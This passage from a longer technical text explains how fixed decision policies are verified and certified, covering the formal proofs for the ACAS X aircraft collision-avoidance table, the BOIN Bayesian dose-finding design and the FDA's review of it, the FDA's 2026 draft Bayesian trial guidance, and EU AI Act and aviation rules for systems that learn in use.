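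ACAS X therefore resembles a policy for a partially observable system. But its designers fixed the probabilities of aircraft movements before computing the table, without using Bayesian reinforcement learning, and the system does not revise them in flight.

The ACAS X table covers 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice, too many for anyone to read. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, also considered the table too large to verify directly, so they proved in which regions each advisory is safe and then compared those regions with the table.

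For the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the proof uses the slowest response that counts as following it. The pilot takes five seconds to react, accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches the required rate, and then holds that rate. Every faster response keeps the aircraft on or above this path. An intruder is therefore safe if it always stays more than 100 feet below the path or more than 500 feet away horizontally. The theorem states that if every advisory meets its condition when the system issues it, the two aircraft never come within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The theorem prover KeYmaera, a computer program, checked the proof.

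The theorem assumes that the intruder keeps a constant speed and direction and that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn. It cannot guarantee that a safe advisory always exists, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extended the proof to advice that is safe only if the system can correct it later. They checked the table of one development version, run 13, which took about eight days on a 480-core cluster. A counterexample is a state in which the table's advisory fails the condition but another would pass. The ranges cover different assumptions about how quickly and how strongly the pilot reacts.

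| Condition | Counterexamples | States where no advisory passes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe even if the pilot follows the advisory forever | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
| Safe if a later advisory can correct it | 32 to 899 million | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The first check covered the 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force, so about 8% of them were counterexamples. Most of these counterexamples are not dangerous. To avoid alarming the pilot unnecessarily, ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, which is why the second condition gives far fewer counterexamples. The conditions are also stricter than safety requires, so advice that fails them may still be safe.

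Some counterexamples did reveal bad advice. In one, the pilot's aircraft is climbing on a path that would miss the intruder, but the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot stops climbing at once and no further advice follows, the two aircraft come dangerously close. The ACAS X team had found the same problem independently in simulations and was correcting it in a later version.

Jeannin and colleagues point out that the check of the table was a very thorough test but not a proof. It covered the states stored in the table but not the interpolated scores between them, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft. This assumption leaves out the Bayesian part of the policy. Suppose the measurements make it 70% likely that the intruder is above and 30% likely that it is below. The belief-weighted scores may favour descending, which could be provably safe in the first case and dangerous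 in the second. A stricter check would require each advisory to be safe in every state that is plausible given the measurements. That would reject more advisories, and in some situations none would pass.

Later work addresses some of the other limits. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that automatically generates a directly checkable description of the safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the safety proof from one description of the region to an equivalent one without starting again.

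### A Bayesian rule that fits in a table

Some cancer drug trials use a Bayesian policy that doctors can read in full before the first patient arrives. Doctors often use an early trial to find the dose at which the probability of severe side effects is closest to a target, such as 30%. They start by giving a small group the lowest dose, then raise, keep or lower the dose for the next group.

The Bayesian Optimal Interval design (BOIN) bases each decision on three hypotheses about the current dose. The probability of severe side effects is either on target (φ), too low (φ₁, by default 0.6φ) or too high (φ₂, by default 1.4φ), and each hypothesis has a prior probability of one third. BOIN chooses the cut-offs that minimise the probability of a wrong decision. The dose goes up if the observed share of patients with severe side effects is at most

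λ₁ = ln[ (1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ) ] / ln[ φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ)) ]

and a similar formula gives the cut-off λ₂ above which it goes down. For a target of 30%, they are 0.236 and 0.359. A separate safety rule removes a dose and all higher ones if, after at least three patients, the posterior probability that it exceeds the target is above 95%. The table applies both rules to the number of patients with severe side effects.

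| Patients treated at this dose | Raise the dose | Keep it | Lower it | Remove this dose and all higher ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |

If two of six patients have severe side effects, the next group gets the same dose. A doctor can follow this rule without calculating a posterior, because the table already contains the result of every update. The cut-offs are the same for any number of patients because the three hypotheses have equal prior probabilities. With other priors, the cut-offs would vary with the number of patients and might cross.

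The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined both the mathematics and the performance of this policy, BOIN. FDA's *Statistical Review and Evaluation* reports errors in the original derivation, including a case in which the published cut-off did not minimise the probability of error. The developers revised the design after three rounds of questions. One correction was to lower the dose only if the observed share is above the cut-off, not equal to it. The reviewers also noted that the safety rule uses a uniform prior, whereas the cut-offs allow only three possible probabilities.

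The evidence on performance was a simulation study submitted by the developers. It used 1,000 randomly generated relationships between dose and side effects, with 2,000 simulated trials for each. Every trial had six doses and up to 36 patients, treated in groups of three. BOIN and several similar designs chose the correct dose about 15% to 20% more often than the traditional "3+3" rule. BOIN was no better than that rule at avoiding overly toxic doses. The safest design in the study, the Bayesian logistic regression model, chose the correct dose less often than the traditional rule.

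Simulation works well here because the table fixes the decision for every possible history, so a computer can run the exact policy that the doctors will use. For example, if a dose causes severe side effects in 42% of patients, the rule still has a 0.58³, or about 20%, chance of raising the dose after the first three patients. But the results apply only to the kinds of drug simulated. FDA's *Determination Letter* warns that BOIN may be inaccurate if side effects appear late, or if they do not become steadily more likely as the dose rises, as can happen when patients receive several drugs.

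The letter declares the revised design "fit-for-purpose" when it uses equal prior probabilities, and does not rule out other designs. The FDA list of accepted tools dates this decision to 10 December 2021. The decision covers BOIN as a method, so using it in a particular trial still has to be justified.

### When the FDA accepts a posterior as evidence

In January 2026, the agency published draft guidance on larger questions, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It is not binding, and it mainly concerns trials that use Bayesian methods to show that a drug is safe and effective. Such a trial usually succeeds if

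Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required posterior probability.

The guidance describes several ways to choose these thresholds. One is to calibrate them so that an ineffective drug rarely passes the trial, typically at most 2.5% of the time. This limits the error rate over repeated trials, assuming the drug does not work. For complicated trials, the developers must show by simulation that the limit holds across all plausible assumptions. If they analyse the data several times during the trial, the limit applies to all the analyses together, which prevents the problem with Belzner and Wirsing's stopping rule. The guidance also suggests a sceptical prior, which offsets lucky early results, so stopping early requires stronger evidence.

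Another way is to interpret the posterior directly. If the posterior probability that a drug works is 98%, there is a 2% probability that it does not, and the agency can decide whether that is low enough. This is appropriate only if the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. Developers must specify and justify the prior in advance, and should test how the trial would perform if the drug's true effect were drawn from a different prior. The guidance cites Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent bowel infections that the agency approved in 2022. The main analysis of its final trial formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product.

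Certifiers of control policies could adopt the same division. A company that used a uniform prior and a stopping rule would have to show that its error rate is acceptable for every true success probability near the requirement. A company that wanted credit for earlier machines or for a formal proof could use an informative prior, but would have to defend it before testing begins.

### Rules for systems that learn in operation

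The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has explicit rules for systems that continue to learn in use. Its definition of an AI system covers systems whether or not they adapt after deployment. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, Article 15 requires its developers to remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

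Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, which have their own safety legislation. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers freeze before approval. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, also from 2024, separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which change in use. For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to manage software updates and to check whether each one affects the vehicle's approval. It was written for updates that manufacturers send to vehicles, so it fits poorly with a controller that revises its own belief while driving.

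The AI Act does not define "continues to learn", and it is debatable whether the phrase covers a belief-updating policy. The policy's actions change with experience, but the rule that turns histories into actions is fixed before deployment. Under Article 43, the answer may matter little for a system like the cart on the ramp. The provider can document the prior, the update, the decision rule and every belief the policy can reach, so the provider has determined any later change in behaviour in advance. If a system retrains a neural network in the field, its provider would find it much harder to describe the changes in advance.
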